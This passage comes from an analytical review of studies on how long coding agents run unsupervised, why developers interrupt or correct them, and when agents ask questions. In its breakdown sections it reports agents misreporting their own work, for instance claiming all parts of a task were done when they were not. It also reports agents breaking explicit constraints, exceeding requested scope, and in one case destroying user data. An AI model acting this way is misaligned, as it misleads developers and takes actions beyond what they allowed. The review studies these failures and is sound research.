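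The rise in the tail may also have more than one cause. The 99.9th percentile grew smoothly across model releases, and Anthropic argues that better models alone should have caused sudden jumps. It concludes that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements probably contributed. It also takes the trend as one sign of a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than they exercise in use. But the chart shows a seven-day average across all users, so even a large jump in capability will look gradual if people switch to a new model over several weeks.

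### Long turns in client companies

Jellyfish, which sells software for managing engineering teams, published its analysis of Claude Code use at client companies in June 2026. It has a commercial interest in showing that companies need to measure their agents, but its data are still useful because they come from commercial teams, who are largely absent from SWE-chat.

The one-minute median is imprecise because Jellyfish Research adds one minute to the difference between a turn's start and end, so no turn can be recorded as shorter than a minute. Medians of 20 and 45 seconds could both appear as one minute. Jellyfish sometimes calls the units it measures "sessions", though its definitions suggest that they are turns.

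Jellyfish's 94 minutes include periods when the agent was inactive. Jellyfish ends a turn just before the user's next activity, so some durations may include time after the agent had finished. In a small sample of the longest runs, one agent had spent more than three hours waiting for an automated build and test process, and another was repeating a scheduled check every ten minutes without producing anything. The difference from the 45 to 55 minutes in the other two sources may therefore come partly from how Jellyfish defines a turn.

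Jellyfish did find a jump in the 99.9th percentile of turn length when Opus 4.7 came out. It had stayed between about 70 and 100 minutes with Opus 4.6, then rose above 150 minutes during early adoption of Opus 4.7 and settled near 90 by late April. The peak may reflect who tried the model first, since enthusiasts may have saved their biggest jobs for it. There were also fewer turns in those first days, so a handful of very long ones could have raised the percentile a lot.

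Jellyfish reports low supervision in 83% of the longest 0.1% of turns, compared with 9% of the shortest 90%. "Low" means that the human was active for no more than 30% of the turn. Much of this difference arises because the measure is a share of the turn's length. One minute of typing is half of a two-minute turn but only about 1% of a 94-minute turn. The measure also seems to count a developer who watches the screen for an hour without needing to type as barely involved.

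Jellyfish also presents long turns as more productive, but they may produce fewer commits per hour of running time. The longest 0.1% of turns averaged 0.404 commits each, about 20 times the 0.020 for turns below the 90th percentile. If those shorter turns averaged two minutes, they would produce 0.6 commits per hour, while a 94-minute turn averaging 0.404 commits would produce only 0.26 per hour. The average also means that at least 60% of the longest turns had no commit linked to them, though some of that work may have been committed later.

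### Many agents at once on Codex

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's Codex data to report the total time each user's agents ran in a day, which doesn't show how long they ran before anyone stepped in. On 11 June 2026, the median was 2.5 hours among OpenAI employees who used Codex that day. Employees at the 99th percentile recently averaged about 71 hours a day, which is possible only because they ran several agents at once.

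The 71-hour total can't show how long any agent worked before a person stepped in. It could come from three agents running almost around the clock or from 284 turns of 15 minutes each. It includes some waiting, because gaps of up to 30 minutes count, and it excludes non-interactive runs such as batch scripts.

Outside OpenAI, daily running time was much lower, and the median user ran Codex only occasionally during the day. Daily running time at the 99th percentile grew by about 25% for users on business plans and 50% for those on personal plans over the period studied. Roughly two-thirds of users in both groups never had two turns running at the same time in the week before 11 June. Within OpenAI, only 10.7% of users never had two turns running at the same time, and 28.6% had five or more agents running at once at some point.

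Users also gave Codex larger tasks, measured by a classifier's estimate of how long the work would take an experienced person. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that in May 2026, more than 70% of individual users asked for at least one task of over an hour. Johnston and colleagues found that the share who asked for at least one task of more than eight hours had risen from 2.1% to 25.6%.

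Part of that increase could come from people using Codex more. If 1% of requests are that large, a user who makes five requests a month has about a 5% chance of making at least one large request, while a user who makes 30 has a 26% chance. The first turn in a conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to involve over an hour of human work, which suggests that people start with a large task and then ask for smaller changes.

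### Large tasks still need people

An agent can complete a large task without running unattended for long. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), over half of the successful "4–8 hour" tasks in the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. The hours are an estimate of how long a person would need, as with METR's time horizons. An agent might finish such a task in 40 minutes, with a researcher correcting it twice.

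The finding covers OpenAI's own research staff, who know the tools unusually well and work with few limits on use. A classifier judged whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. Even so, fewer than half of the successful tasks were completed without an intervention, which could be a one-line correction or a complete change of approach. The figure doesn't include tasks that failed because nobody stepped in. OpenAI says agents still need significant human steering, especially on complex tasks.

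Anthropic reports that its own staff intervened an average of 3.3 times per session in December 2025, down from 5.4 in August. Over the same months, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is a good sign, because fewer interventions with worse results would have suggested neglect. But the success rate covers only the hardest tasks, while the intervention figure covers all sessions. Interventions are also counted per session, so shorter sessions could explain the whole drop if, for example, the average length fell from nine turns to five and a half.

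## Why developers interrupt, correct or abandon a run

A developer can interrupt an agent while it is working, push back after it has finished, or abandon the run. In the rate-limit job, the developer interrupts if she presses a key to stop the agent when it starts rewriting the login system. She pushes back if she lets it finish, tries the result and types "the counter still doesn't reset". She abandons the run if she closes the window and writes the ten lines herself.

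Interruptions and pushback appear in the logs, but abandonment may not, because a session that a developer gave up on can end the same way as one that met her needs.

### How often developers step in

In the Claude Code sessions in SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back after 45.7%, for a total of 50.2%. In one interruption, a user had asked for an update to a project's README file, but the agent began running installation commands. The user stopped it and resent the request word for word.

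Baumann and colleagues divide pushback into three kinds:

- A correction supplies missing information or a new direction. One user pointed out that the agent had overlooked a data field it could have used.
- A rejection refuses the work. One user undid changes the agent had already committed and asked for a completely different approach.
- A failure report tells the agent that something doesn't work. One agent announced a successful fix, and the user replied with a screenshot of the feature still broken.

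Pushback and interruption rates hardly depend on who wrote the code. Users pushed back after about 46% of turns in every coding mode, and the interruption rate stayed between 3.5% and 5.2%. Pushback doesn't prove that vibe coders read the code, though, since they can discover that a button does nothing by running the program.

The kind of work matters more. In a group of prompts about the user interfaces of websites and apps, users pushed back 74% of the time. This may be partly because layout is hard to describe in advance but easy to judge on sight. Users also interrupted and pushed back more when asking the agent to write code than when asking it to explain or test code.

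Pushback includes more than agent failures, so agents don't necessarily fail in half of all turns. The classifier's instructions count a change of mind as a correction, so a user who decides to skip the tests after all is pushing back, even if the agent did what she had asked. In uncertain cases, the classifier must also lean towards pushback if the prompt contains words such as "wrong" or "broken". Both rules tend to raise the total, and the labels were only 79% accurate.

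Many interruptions also come before the agent has changed anything. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last action was to present a finished plan, although such actions make up only 0.1% of all tool calls. SWE-chat contains 2,966 of these plans, and roughly a third of them ended in an interruption if Claude Code accounts for 69% of prompts, as it does of sessions. Claude Code users reject a similar share of plans in Anthropic's data (39%), so many of these interruptions are probably rejected plans.

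### Reasons for stepping in

In its February study, Anthropic had Claude read 500,000 interruptions with the surrounding session, infer a reason for each, and group similar reasons. Wu and colleagues asked developers why they intervene and let them choose several answers. The table lists the leading reasons from each source, but reasons in the same row do not correspond to each other.

| Anthropic: why users interrupted | Share of interruptions | Wu and colleagues: why developers intervene | Share of developers |
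|---|---|---|---|
| To give missing technical context or corrections | 32% | Agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction | 65% |
| Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% | Agent chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach | 54% |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | Agent changed more than requested | 51% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% | Agent was about to modify files it should not touch | 35% |
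| To change the requirements | 5% | Agent was about to run a risky or destructive command | 34% |

The percentages can't be compared because the survey counts developers and the logs count interruptions. Suppose each of 100 developers stops an agent 49 times a month for misunderstanding the task and once for a dangerous command. In a survey, all 100 could give both reasons, so each reason would score 100%. In the logs, misunderstandings would account for 98% of interruptions and dangerous commands for 2%. So a third of developers can say they step in over risky commands even though such commands aren't among the five reasons Anthropic lists.

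Each method also has limits. Claude can infer a reason only from the transcript, and a developer who stopped the agent because she had a meeting may not have typed that. Anthropic's five reasons add up to 68%, and it says the list is not exhaustive. Survey respondents know why they stepped in, but they may remember the annoying or alarming cases best. "Intervening" could also include corrections made after the agent has finished.

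Redirecting the agent is still the top reason for stepping in in both sources. Developers mostly do so because the agent is solving the wrong problem or lacks information they have. One of Wu and colleagues' respondents described spending more time "explaining the codebase and correcting assumptions". Permission prompts are poorly suited to catching these problems because each prompt covers a single action, and every action can be harmless even when the task as a whole is going wrong.

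Not every interruption means the agent failed. The last three reasons in Anthropic's list, which account for 19% of interruptions, are that the user had enough help, wanted to take over or had changed their mind. Even the largest group includes both agents' mistakes and information the user may have forgotten to give. A high interruption rate can therefore mean that agents are doing badly or that people are watching them closely, which matters when explaining why experienced users interrupt more often.

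### Breakdowns in 20,574 sessions

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of what goes wrong in real use. It covers 20,574 sessions from 1,639 public projects. Most came from SpecStory, a tool that exports chat histories, and 5,785 came from the first release of SWE-chat, so the study is not fully independent of Baumann and colleagues' work. About 60% of the sessions were in code editors such as Cursor, and the rest were on the command line.

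The researchers looked for "misalignment", meaning a breakdown between developer and agent that shows up when the developer corrects the agent or pushes back. A language model, GPT-5.4, read each session and listed possible episodes with quotations as evidence. A second pass discarded nearly half of them because the evidence didn't support them, leaving 16,118 of 29,896.

This second pass was needed because the model often flagged agent behaviour that the developer had not complained about, or treated work as missing when it had happened outside the log. Two people checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% of them genuine. They also read 30 whole sessions and found that the method had missed fairly little.

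The model then labelled the form of each episode. An episode can have more than one form, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| What went wrong | All episodes | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent broke an explicit constraint | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Agent misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Agent misreported its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Agent wrote faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
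| Agent misdiagnosed the project or the problem | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Agent went beyond the request | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| Agent ran a malformed command or tool call | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

Faulty code was only the fourth most common reason developers interrupted, corrected or abandoned a run. Agents more often broke a rule the developer had stated, for example by turning a small change to one database column into a full migration procedure. When agents misread a request, their interpretation was usually plausible. For example, one developer asked for pagination, got a page that loads more items as the user scrolls, and then asked how to get to the next page.

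In a typical case of misreporting, a developer asked an agent to verify that a task was finished, and the agent replied that all ten parts were complete. The developer then tried the feature and got an error because a database column didn't exist. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 41% of respondents said they often encountered agents that claimed to be done while parts were missing or broken.

The order of the categories partly reflects what developers choose to complain about. A developer who quietly fixes a small bug in her editor leaves no pushback in the log, but she is more likely to say something when the agent keeps ignoring an instruction. Tang and colleagues acknowledge this, so faulty code is probably more common than the table suggests.

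### Where the breakdowns come from

The same model assigned each episode a cause, or occasionally two:

| Cause | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Failure to follow a clear instruction | 36.5% |
| Impossible to determine from the log | 26.9% |
| Vague, incomplete or inconsistent instruction | 15.4% |
| Acting before learning enough about the project | 11.1% |
| Expanding the scope of the task | 9.5% |
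| Losing earlier context | 4.3% |
| Letting a default override an explicit constraint | 2.4% |

The largest category explains less than it seems to, because 74% of the episodes in which an agent broke an explicit constraint are attributed to "failure to follow a clear instruction", which nearly restates the problem. The label doesn't show whether the model overlooked the instruction, gave it too little weight or misunderstood it. Cause labels were also among the least reliable, matching the researchers' own in 72 of 100 test cases.

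The third row shows that vague requests contributed to 15% of all episodes, but to 44% of those in which the agent misread what the developer wanted. Clearer prompts could therefore prevent many of these misunderstandings, but they would do little about agents that ignore instructions.

Developers often can't write a complete request at the start. In an earlier study of 11,579 editor sessions from Cursor and GitHub Copilot, Tang and colleagues found that people rarely specified a task fully in advance and instead refined it from one prompt to the next, often after seeing what the agent had made. They also asked the agent to explain code and check results, and kept adjusting how it worked. Both studies draw on SpecStory exports, so they probably share many sessions.

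Some pushback is therefore a normal part of the work. A developer may not know that she wants numbered pages until she sees the agent's endless scroll. She could write a longer prompt to avoid the correction, but that might take longer than correcting the agent.

This helps explain a large gap between the two studies. Baumann and colleagues found pushback after 46 of every 100 turns, while Tang and colleagues found about five misalignments per 100 turns on the command line. Around 70% of Tang and colleagues' command-line sessions came from SWE-chat. Restoring every claim that their second pass discarded would raise their rate only to about ten. One misalignment can lead to several rounds of pushback, and Tang and colleagues required evidence that the agent had departed from what the developer said or meant. The pushback rate overstates how often agents fail, and the misalignment rate probably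 understates it because it leaves out every problem that developers fixed without comment.

### What the breakdowns cost and who resolved them

Most breakdowns did no lasting damage. Tang and colleagues found that 90.5% only wasted the developer's effort or reduced their trust. Another 8.4% damaged the code or another system in a way that was easy to reverse, such as a broken build. Only 11 episodes, or 0.07%, did damage that was hard to reverse. In one, an agent helping with passwordless login repeatedly changed a cloud service's settings, and the developer reported that it had destroyed existing user data.

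The 0.07% figure is rough. The model's severity labels matched the researchers' in only 64 of 100 cases. When the team repeated the analysis on 500 sessions with Claude Opus 4.8, severe damage stayed below 2%. This supports the conclusion that severe damage is rare, but the rate could still be many times higher than 0.07%. Because the sessions come from public projects, they may also include fewer systems where a mistake would do serious damage.

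Only 9.3% of episodes had a resolution visible in the log. In 91.5% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back. Developers said they had taken over in 5.5%, and agents corrected themselves in 3.0%. Tang and colleagues see this as a sign that safety depends on developers' oversight. That may be true, but their method almost guarantees the result because it counts only episodes in which a developer pushed back, which leaves out mistakes that agents notice and repair before the developer says anything.

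Some of the other 90.7% may have been fixed. Developers tend to report failures and rarely confirm successes, so they often move on to the next task once a problem is solved.

### Editors, the command line and change over time

Nearly half of misalignment episodes on the command line involved a broken constraint, compared with about a third in editors. Tang and colleagues conclude that command-line sessions are more prone to this problem, but the estimated rate per turn is higher in editors. Misalignment occurred about 13 times per 100 turns in editors and five times on the command line. Multiplying these rates by the shares gives roughly 4.3 broken constraints per 100 turns in editors and 2.5 on the command line. Command-line sessions have more turns, so each session may still contain more violations.

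Among episodes that harmed a system, 7.8% of those on the command line affected something outside the project, compared with 1.6% of those in an editor. This is unsurprising because command-line agents more often deploy software and call outside services. Command-line and editor users also used different agents for different tasks, so the interface may not be the cause.

Misalignments per turn fell between February 2025 and April 2026, by about 12 per 100 turns according to a fitted trend. Part of the drop probably came from the growing share of command-line sessions, which have a lower rate. But even a complete switch from editors to the command line would lower the rate by only about eight per 100 turns, so agents or their users probably improved as well.

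Broken constraints and misreported work made up a growing share of the remaining cases. Neither necessarily became more frequent, because a category's share also grows when it shrinks more slowly than the total. The evidence is stronger for broken constraints, whose share rose by a statistically significant amount both in editors and on the command line. The share of misreported work also rose in both settings, but neither rise was statistically significant on its own.

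Misalignments also tended to recur from one session to the next within a project. A session had one 52% of the time when the previous session did, compared with 34% when it didn't. This could be because the project is confusing or because the developer is demanding and comments on every mistake.

### Automatic corrections at Meta

A study inside Meta avoids two of these limits, since it covers private company code and doesn't need a developer to complain. Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Wink*, used classifiers to search about 42,900 agent runs from five weeks of ordinary work for misbehaviour. They found at least one kind in 29.2% of runs:

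- The agent didn't follow instructions in 16.0% of runs.
- It repeatedly failed to use a tool correctly in 14.0%.
- It made changes nobody had requested in 6.6%.
- It got stuck in a loop in 5.2%.

Ignored instructions come first, as in Tang and colleagues' data. Tool failures rank much higher than malformed commands do in that data, perhaps because agents often make these errors without anyone mentioning them. Meta's agents also use many internal tools that are unlikely to have been in the models' training data. The researchers created the categories by reading runs that users had marked "Dislike", so they may have missed problems that users don't notice.

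The newer Claude Opus 4.5 ignored instructions in fewer runs than Sonnet 4.5 (13.2% versus 18.7%) but got stuck in loops in more of them (3.6% versus 2.2%). Developers may well interrupt a looping agent because it seems slow, which is the second most common reason for interrupting in Anthropic's list.

Nanda and colleagues then built Wink, a system that checks a run at regular intervals while the agent works. When Wink detects misbehaviour, it adds a correction to the text the agent receives, and the developer doesn't see the correction. For instance, if an agent keeps rereading an unchanged file, the correction is an instruction to use the contents it already has.

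A 15-day test switched Wink on for half of Meta's traffic and left it off for the other half. With Wink on, engineers intervened significantly less often per session, and the agents used fewer tokens and made fewer tool errors. Because both groups worked over the same period with the same agents, the test is better evidence of cause and effect than any of the log studies. Some of the corrections developers make are evidently routine enough for software to take over.

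The reported recovery rate is less convincing. A language model classified the agent as having recovered in 91% of runs in which Wink corrected it only once. But that group favors successes, because a failed first correction was more likely to trigger a second. In runs with several corrections, the rate was about 80%. Fewer human interventions also don't prove that the finished code was better, since developers may check an agent less closely when it looks more orderly.

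### Abandoned runs

In its June study, Anthropic measured abandonment among sessions that showed clear evidence of failure, such as an error, a failed test, repeated attempts at the same thing or a frustrated user. Anthropic counts such a session as abandoned if its classifier judges that the session failed, without even partial success, and no code was written.

By this definition, people whom the classifier rated as novices at the task abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. These figures are adjusted for the kind and value of the work, the month, the subject and whether the user had a software-related job. The share of all sessions abandoned is lower, because the figures cover only troubled sessions.

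Two things contribute to the gap. Novices fail more often once they are in trouble, with 60% of their troubled sessions reaching at least partial success, compared with about 80% for users rated intermediate or higher. Novices' failed sessions are also more likely to produce no code. About half of their troubled sessions that failed produced none, compared with between a quarter and a little over a third for more expert users.

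Under this definition, an abandoned session is roughly one that failed and produced no code, whether or not the developer gave up. If an agent writes 500 lines and the developer deletes them all, the session doesn't count as abandoned, because code was written. A failed attempt to plan a project or analyse a document can count, even if the user never wanted code and kept trying to the end.

SWE-chat provides even less evidence, because it includes only sessions in which something was committed. Baumann and colleagues read its 50 sessions with the lowest success ratings. In the two most common patterns, either the user interrupted the agent and the session ended before it had delivered anything useful, or the agent's work had nothing to do with the request.

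When a log stops, researchers often can't tell why. The developer may have given up, run out of her usage allowance, finished the job by hand or got the one answer she needed. Tang and colleagues' second pass discarded about 1,800 claims of misalignment because the session had ended before the agent could finish, and an early end doesn't show whether the agent was failing.

Developers may also abandon a session without abandoning the task. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 37% of developers said they often restarted sessions that had become too long or confused. If a developer closes a confused session before it produces any code and finishes the task in a new one, Anthropic's method could record one abandonment and one success, even though restarting was sensible. To distinguish restarts from abandoned tasks, researchers would have to follow each task across sessions.

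## When the agent stops to ask

An agent can also end its run early by pausing to ask the user a question. This is called an agent-initiated stop. The model generates these questions, whereas the surrounding program shows permission prompts whenever a setting requires them, so a developer in bypass mode can still get questions.

### What a question costs

In the rate-limit job, the agent has to decide where to store the request count. Asking interrupts the developer, who has to understand the question and answer it, but if the agent guesses wrong, she has to notice the mistake and have the code rewritten. Wu and colleagues describe the same tradeoff, citing a 1999 paper by the computer scientist Eric Horvitz.

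In simple terms, asking is worthwhile when

*p* × *R* > *Q*

where *p* is the chance that the agent's guess is wrong, *R* is the time a wrong guess would cost, and *Q* is the time the question costs. Suppose the question takes three minutes of the developer's time, including the time she needs to get back to her other work. If a wrong guess about storage costs her an hour, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a wrong guess is above 5%. If the choice is the wording of an error message, which she can change in two minutes, it should never ask.

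The timing of a question also matters. If the agent asks in the first minute, the developer is probably still at her keyboard, and no work has been lost. Twenty minutes later she may be in a meeting, and the agent has to wait. If it has already written code based on an assumption, she may have to answer the question and then have the code redone.

Frequent questions could also make developers' answers worse. Wu and colleagues found that developers who were more drained by approval requests and other interruptions were somewhat more likely to say they approved code they didn't fully understand. The correlation is weak (0.22) and doesn't show which came first.

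### More questions on harder tasks

Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. Its February study found that, across 500,000 Claude Code sessions, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted more on complex tasks, but interruptions rose more slowly, and Claude asked more often than users interrupted.

On the most complex tasks, the agent asked a question in 16.4% of turns and was interrupted in 7.1%, according to *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026), a blog post by Cosmic, a company that sells AI agents. These figures are second-hand. Anthropic's main text doesn't give them, so Cosmic presumably took them from Anthropic's chart.

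Anthropic says the increase suggests that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. But harder tasks usually take more actions, and each action is another opportunity to ask. An agent with no sense of when it needs help, and a fixed 1% chance of asking at each action, would still ask more than twice as often in turns with 20 actions (about 18%) as in turns with eight (about 8%).

Two results suggest that turn length doesn't fully explain how often agents ask questions. Longer turns also give users more opportunities to interrupt, yet Claude's questions increased faster than interruptions did. In SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues found that agents asked questions in 6.8% of turns when the user wanted code written, compared with 2.7% when the user wanted code explained or tested. Questions were thus 2.5 times as common in the code-writing turns, which lasted only 1.8 times as long on average.

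Neither result shows that the agent asks at the right moments. Anthropic acknowledges that some questions may be unnecessary or badly timed. A proper test would compare the questions an agent asked with the wrong guesses it made without asking.

### Why Claude stops

Anthropic had Claude group the reasons for stopping in 500,000 completed turns, as it did for interruptions. The examples in the table are invented.

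| Reason | Share of stops | Example from the rate-limit job |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | Store the count in a shared database or in each server's memory? |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | What error appears when the service starts? |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Does "per client" mean per account or per network address? |
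| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | What is the password for the test database? |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | Is it all right to restart the service? |

These add up to 92%, because the list covers only common reasons.

Not all of these stops show restraint. Anthropic says Claude "limits its own autonomy" when it could continue alone but asks for guidance instead. An agent without the database password often can't continue, so most of the 12% probably don't fit that description. Some requests for diagnostic information don't fit either, because the error may appear only on the developer's own screen. The agent may therefore have been stuck in somewhere between an eighth and a third of the stops.

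The rate of stops can fall even if Claude asks about design choices just as often. If developers gave agents access to more systems, for example, Claude would stop less often to ask for passwords and test results.

### A much lower rate in SWE-chat

In SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code asked questions in only 3.0–3.2% of turns, depending on the coding mode, while users interrupted 3.5–5.2% of turns. Users therefore interrupted more often than Claude asked, the opposite of what Anthropic found for the same product.

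Baumann and colleagues call the low rate surprising. They suggest that agents may be gaining autonomy faster than they are learning when to ask for guidance, which leaves users to compensate. The nearly identical rates across coding modes somewhat support this, because one might expect an agent to ask more when it is writing almost all the code.

The interruption rates in the two datasets are fairly close. Anthropic's range from about 5% to 9% of turns, depending on the user's experience. The question rates seem to be much further apart. Whatever causes that gap has to affect questions more than interruptions, so a general difference between the two groups of users is less likely to be the main cause.

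Claude Code can ask the developer a question in two ways. It can show a set of options with a tool called AskUserQuestion, or it can end its reply with a question in ordinary text. Baumann and colleagues appear to count only the tool. They don't give a formula, but their appendix labels its example of a clarification stop "AskUserQuestion". The number of calls is also consistent with this. SWE-chat contains 8,601 of them, and if Claude Code accounts for 69% of prompts, as it does of sessions, it has about 158,000 turns. At a rate of 3.1%, each turn with a question would contain between one and two calls on average.

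Anthropic's main text doesn't define a clarification stop, but it lists asking a question as one way a turn can end. In SWE-chat, a call to the AskUserQuestion tool is rarely the last action in a turn, because the agent receives the answer and carries on. The two studies may therefore be counting largely different events. If Claude ends its reply with "Should the limit apply to internal services too?", Anthropic's method would probably count the question, but a count of AskUserQuestion calls would miss it.

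This is the most likely main cause, and anyone can test it by looking for questions in the agent's final messages in SWE-chat's public logs. The test would need to separate requests for clarification from offers such as "Would you like me to commit this?" If Anthropic's classifier counts those offers as requests for clarification, Anthropic's rate is too high.

Anthropic says plan mode may affect its results, because an agent that presents a plan also stops and waits for the user. SWE-chat contains 2,966 presented plans. Counting them as agent-initiated stops would raise the rate of such stops from 3.1% to about 5.0%, if all the plans came from Claude Code and each was in a separate turn without a question.

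Leaving out the 14.7% of interruptions that came just as the agent presented a plan would also lower the interruption rate from 4.5% to about 3.8%. Claude would then stop more often than users interrupt, as in Anthropic's study. The way researchers classify plans can therefore determine which happens more often in SWE-chat, but that alone can't raise Claude's rate of stopping to near 16%.

SWE-chat sessions have nearly 13 prompts each, while Anthropic's later study found about four turns in a typical session. If agents ask mainly at the start of a job, they will ask in a smaller share of turns when sessions are longer. For example, if Claude asked one question in 40% of sessions, it would ask in 10% of turns when sessions have four turns, but in 3.1% when they have 13. Interruptions can happen at any point in a session, so its length would affect their rate less. The public logs allow a direct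 check of this too, by comparing the first turn of each session with later ones.

Even if SWE-chat contains simpler tasks, that probably doesn't fully explain the gap. If Cosmic's 16.4% is right and "more than twice" means between two and three times, Claude asked in roughly 5.5% to 8.2% of turns on even Anthropic's simplest tasks. A dataset of only simple tasks would still have a rate well above 3%.

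The two datasets barely overlap in time, because SWE-chat's logging tool launched publicly only on 10 February 2026. But Baumann and colleagues report that the share of turns with a question stayed fairly stable from January to September, so a gradual change in Claude is unlikely to explain the difference between the datasets. A change just before that period is harder to rule out.

The most common type of user in SWE-chat gives precise technical instructions, which should leave Claude less to ask about. The dataset also leaves out sessions that produced no commit, so if Claude asked for a password and the developer never replied, SWE-chat would probably have no record of the question. Outsiders can't measure how much this matters, because neither the missing sessions nor Anthropic's transcripts are public.

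The 3% figure is best treated as a minimum for how often Claude Code asks, until someone applies one definition to both datasets. It probably leaves out many questions, so it is weak evidence that agents ask too little. The studies do agree that agents ask more when the work is more demanding.

### Where developers want a check-in

Wu and colleagues asked developers when they would like an agent to pause. Most (65%) wanted it to consult them before it touched critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were unclear.

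Developers can partly enforce the first preference themselves with permission rules, which can require approval before the agent deploys anything or edits a particular folder. These rules can't detect an ambiguous instruction, so the second preference depends on the model recognizing that a request has more than one meaning. An agent that settles on a plausible but wrong reading, as in the pagination example, may not detect the ambiguity.

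Developers also seem more willing to give freedom to agents that ask questions. When asked what would make them grant more autonomy, 35% of the 175 who gave a usable answer wanted agents to be more open about their work, a category that includes asking instead of guessing. Wu and colleagues recommend that agents confirm the goal and scope before they start, which is also when a question is likely to be least disruptive.

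The researchers then tested whether the check-ins developers wanted matched the problems that had made them intervene. Using responses from the 196 people who answered both questions, they paired each reason for intervening with each kind of check-in, for a total of 70 pairs.

One pair of answers concerned agents that took too much time or money. Among developers who said they intervened in that case, 63% wanted the agent to check in when its use of time or tokens exceeded expectations, compared with 20% of other developers. According to the statistical test applied to each pair, a gap at least this large would be very unlikely if the two answers were unrelated. The correlation was 0.375, with a plausible range of 0.23 to 0.51.

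Wu and colleagues tested 70 pairs, each made up of a reason and a check-in. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four unrelated pairs could look significant by chance, so the researchers used a correction designed to keep false positives to about 5% of the significant results. Fourteen pairs remained significant, and probably no more than one or two of them are false positives. In all 14, people who gave the reason were more likely to want the check-in. Nine pairs involved agents exceeding the scope of a task, three involved misunderstandings or a wrong direction, and two involved time or cost.

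Wu and colleagues conclude that developers want agents to pause where they have seen agents go wrong. That is plausible, but the interventions and the wish for a pause could instead share a cause. A developer who pays for her own tokens, for example, might both intervene over cost and want a warning about it. People who tick many boxes in any survey would also produce positive links between answers, although this wouldn't easily explain why most of the significant pairs were about related subjects. Some of the links were too uncertain to confirm when the analysis included only the participants recruited through LinkedIn and referrals.

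None of the pairs involving risky commands showed a significant link. One possible reason is that developers want a check before dangerous changes whether or not they have seen an agent attempt one. Permission prompts may also stop many risky commands before anyone has to intervene. The survey included only 196 people, so it could also have missed a modest link.

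## Observation and interview studies of how professionals keep control

Researchers can watch developers work and interview them to find out whether they read diffs or why they trust a passing test. These studies are small, and most describe agents from 2025.

### Thirteen developers at work

Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, observed 13 developers and surveyed 99 others between August and October 2025. All had at least three years of professional experience, with a median of nine years among those observed and ten among those surveyed. Each observed developer brought a task, such as building a login system or debugging a data pipeline, and worked on it for 45 minutes with their usual agent while thinking aloud. A 30-minute interview followed.

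"Vibing" in the title means trusting the agent and forgetting that the code exists, unlike "vibe coding" in SWE-chat. Eight of the 13 developers had the agent write the first version and make the corrections, so their work might well have counted as vibe coding in SWE-chat, even though five of the eight reviewed every change.

The developers kept control starting with the design. Eight wrote the plan themselves, two revised a plan the agent had drafted, and one asked the agent to polish a plan written by people. The other two were only fixing bugs, so they had no new design to plan.

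How the developers controlled the code depended on how well they knew the field. Nine reviewed every change the agent made, and Huang and colleagues describe all nine as working within their expertise. When something was wrong, five of them told the agent to fix it, and four edited the code by hand. One developer told the agent because they wanted its conversation to contain everything that had happened, while another made quick manual edits because this saved explaining the same thing again later.

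Three developers doing unfamiliar work instead stated the requirements and let the agent lead. They didn't necessarily read the code, but they watched the agent's decisions and tried out the program. Two refused to let the agent install extra software libraries, and the third used a debugger to find out why the agent's code misbehaved. The last of the 13 was reorganising code he didn't know. He made the changes himself and had the agent explain how the system fitted together.

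Dividing the effort this way makes sense, because reading a diff helps only if the reader can tell good code from bad. But some faults don't show up in behaviour. A developer new to web services could test the rate limit by sending 101 requests and seeing the last one refused. She wouldn't learn that each server keeps its own count unless she tested with several servers. The two groups may also be less distinct than they appear, because Huang and colleagues list one of the nine as working outside their field in one place and inside it in another.

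### Long plans, short steps

Huang and colleagues also measured the developers' prompts and plans. One researcher counted the separate instructions, or steps, in each.

| Across the 13 developers | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the largest prompt or plan | 43 | 189 | 917 |
| Steps in the largest prompt or plan | 2 | 4 | 71 |
| Most steps carried out from one prompt | 1 | 4 | 13 |
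| Average steps carried out per prompt | 1.0 | 1.8 | 5.0 |

Two developers built plans of 70 and 71 steps with an agent's help, but neither let the agent carry out more than six steps at once. The developer with the 70-step plan averaged 2.2 steps per prompt. At that pace, the whole plan would take about 32 prompts, with a chance to check the work after each one.

Another developer wanted users to be able to score annotations from 1 to 4 by pressing a key. His prompt explained how the feature should behave and listed the steps: change the data type, add the keyboard shortcuts, and draw the scores on the screen. It ended with "Please do just step 1 now." Having the whole plan in the prompt helped the agent choose a suitable data type, but it had permission to carry out only the first step.

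A step is much bigger than a tool call. "Add the keyboard shortcuts" is one step, though the agent may read four files, edit two and run the tests. An average of 1.8 steps per prompt is therefore compatible with the roughly ten actions per prompt that Anthropic found in its June study. Small steps limit how many decisions the agent can make before somebody looks at the result, but don't necessarily limit how many commands it runs.

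### Which tasks they hand over

The survey asked respondents about their most recent agent task and which kinds of work they preferred to do with and without agents. Huang and colleagues sorted the written answers by task and counted how many respondents found agents suitable or unsuitable for each. They used their own judgment to set the cutoff for calling a task suitable or unsuitable at a ratio of 2.5 to 1.

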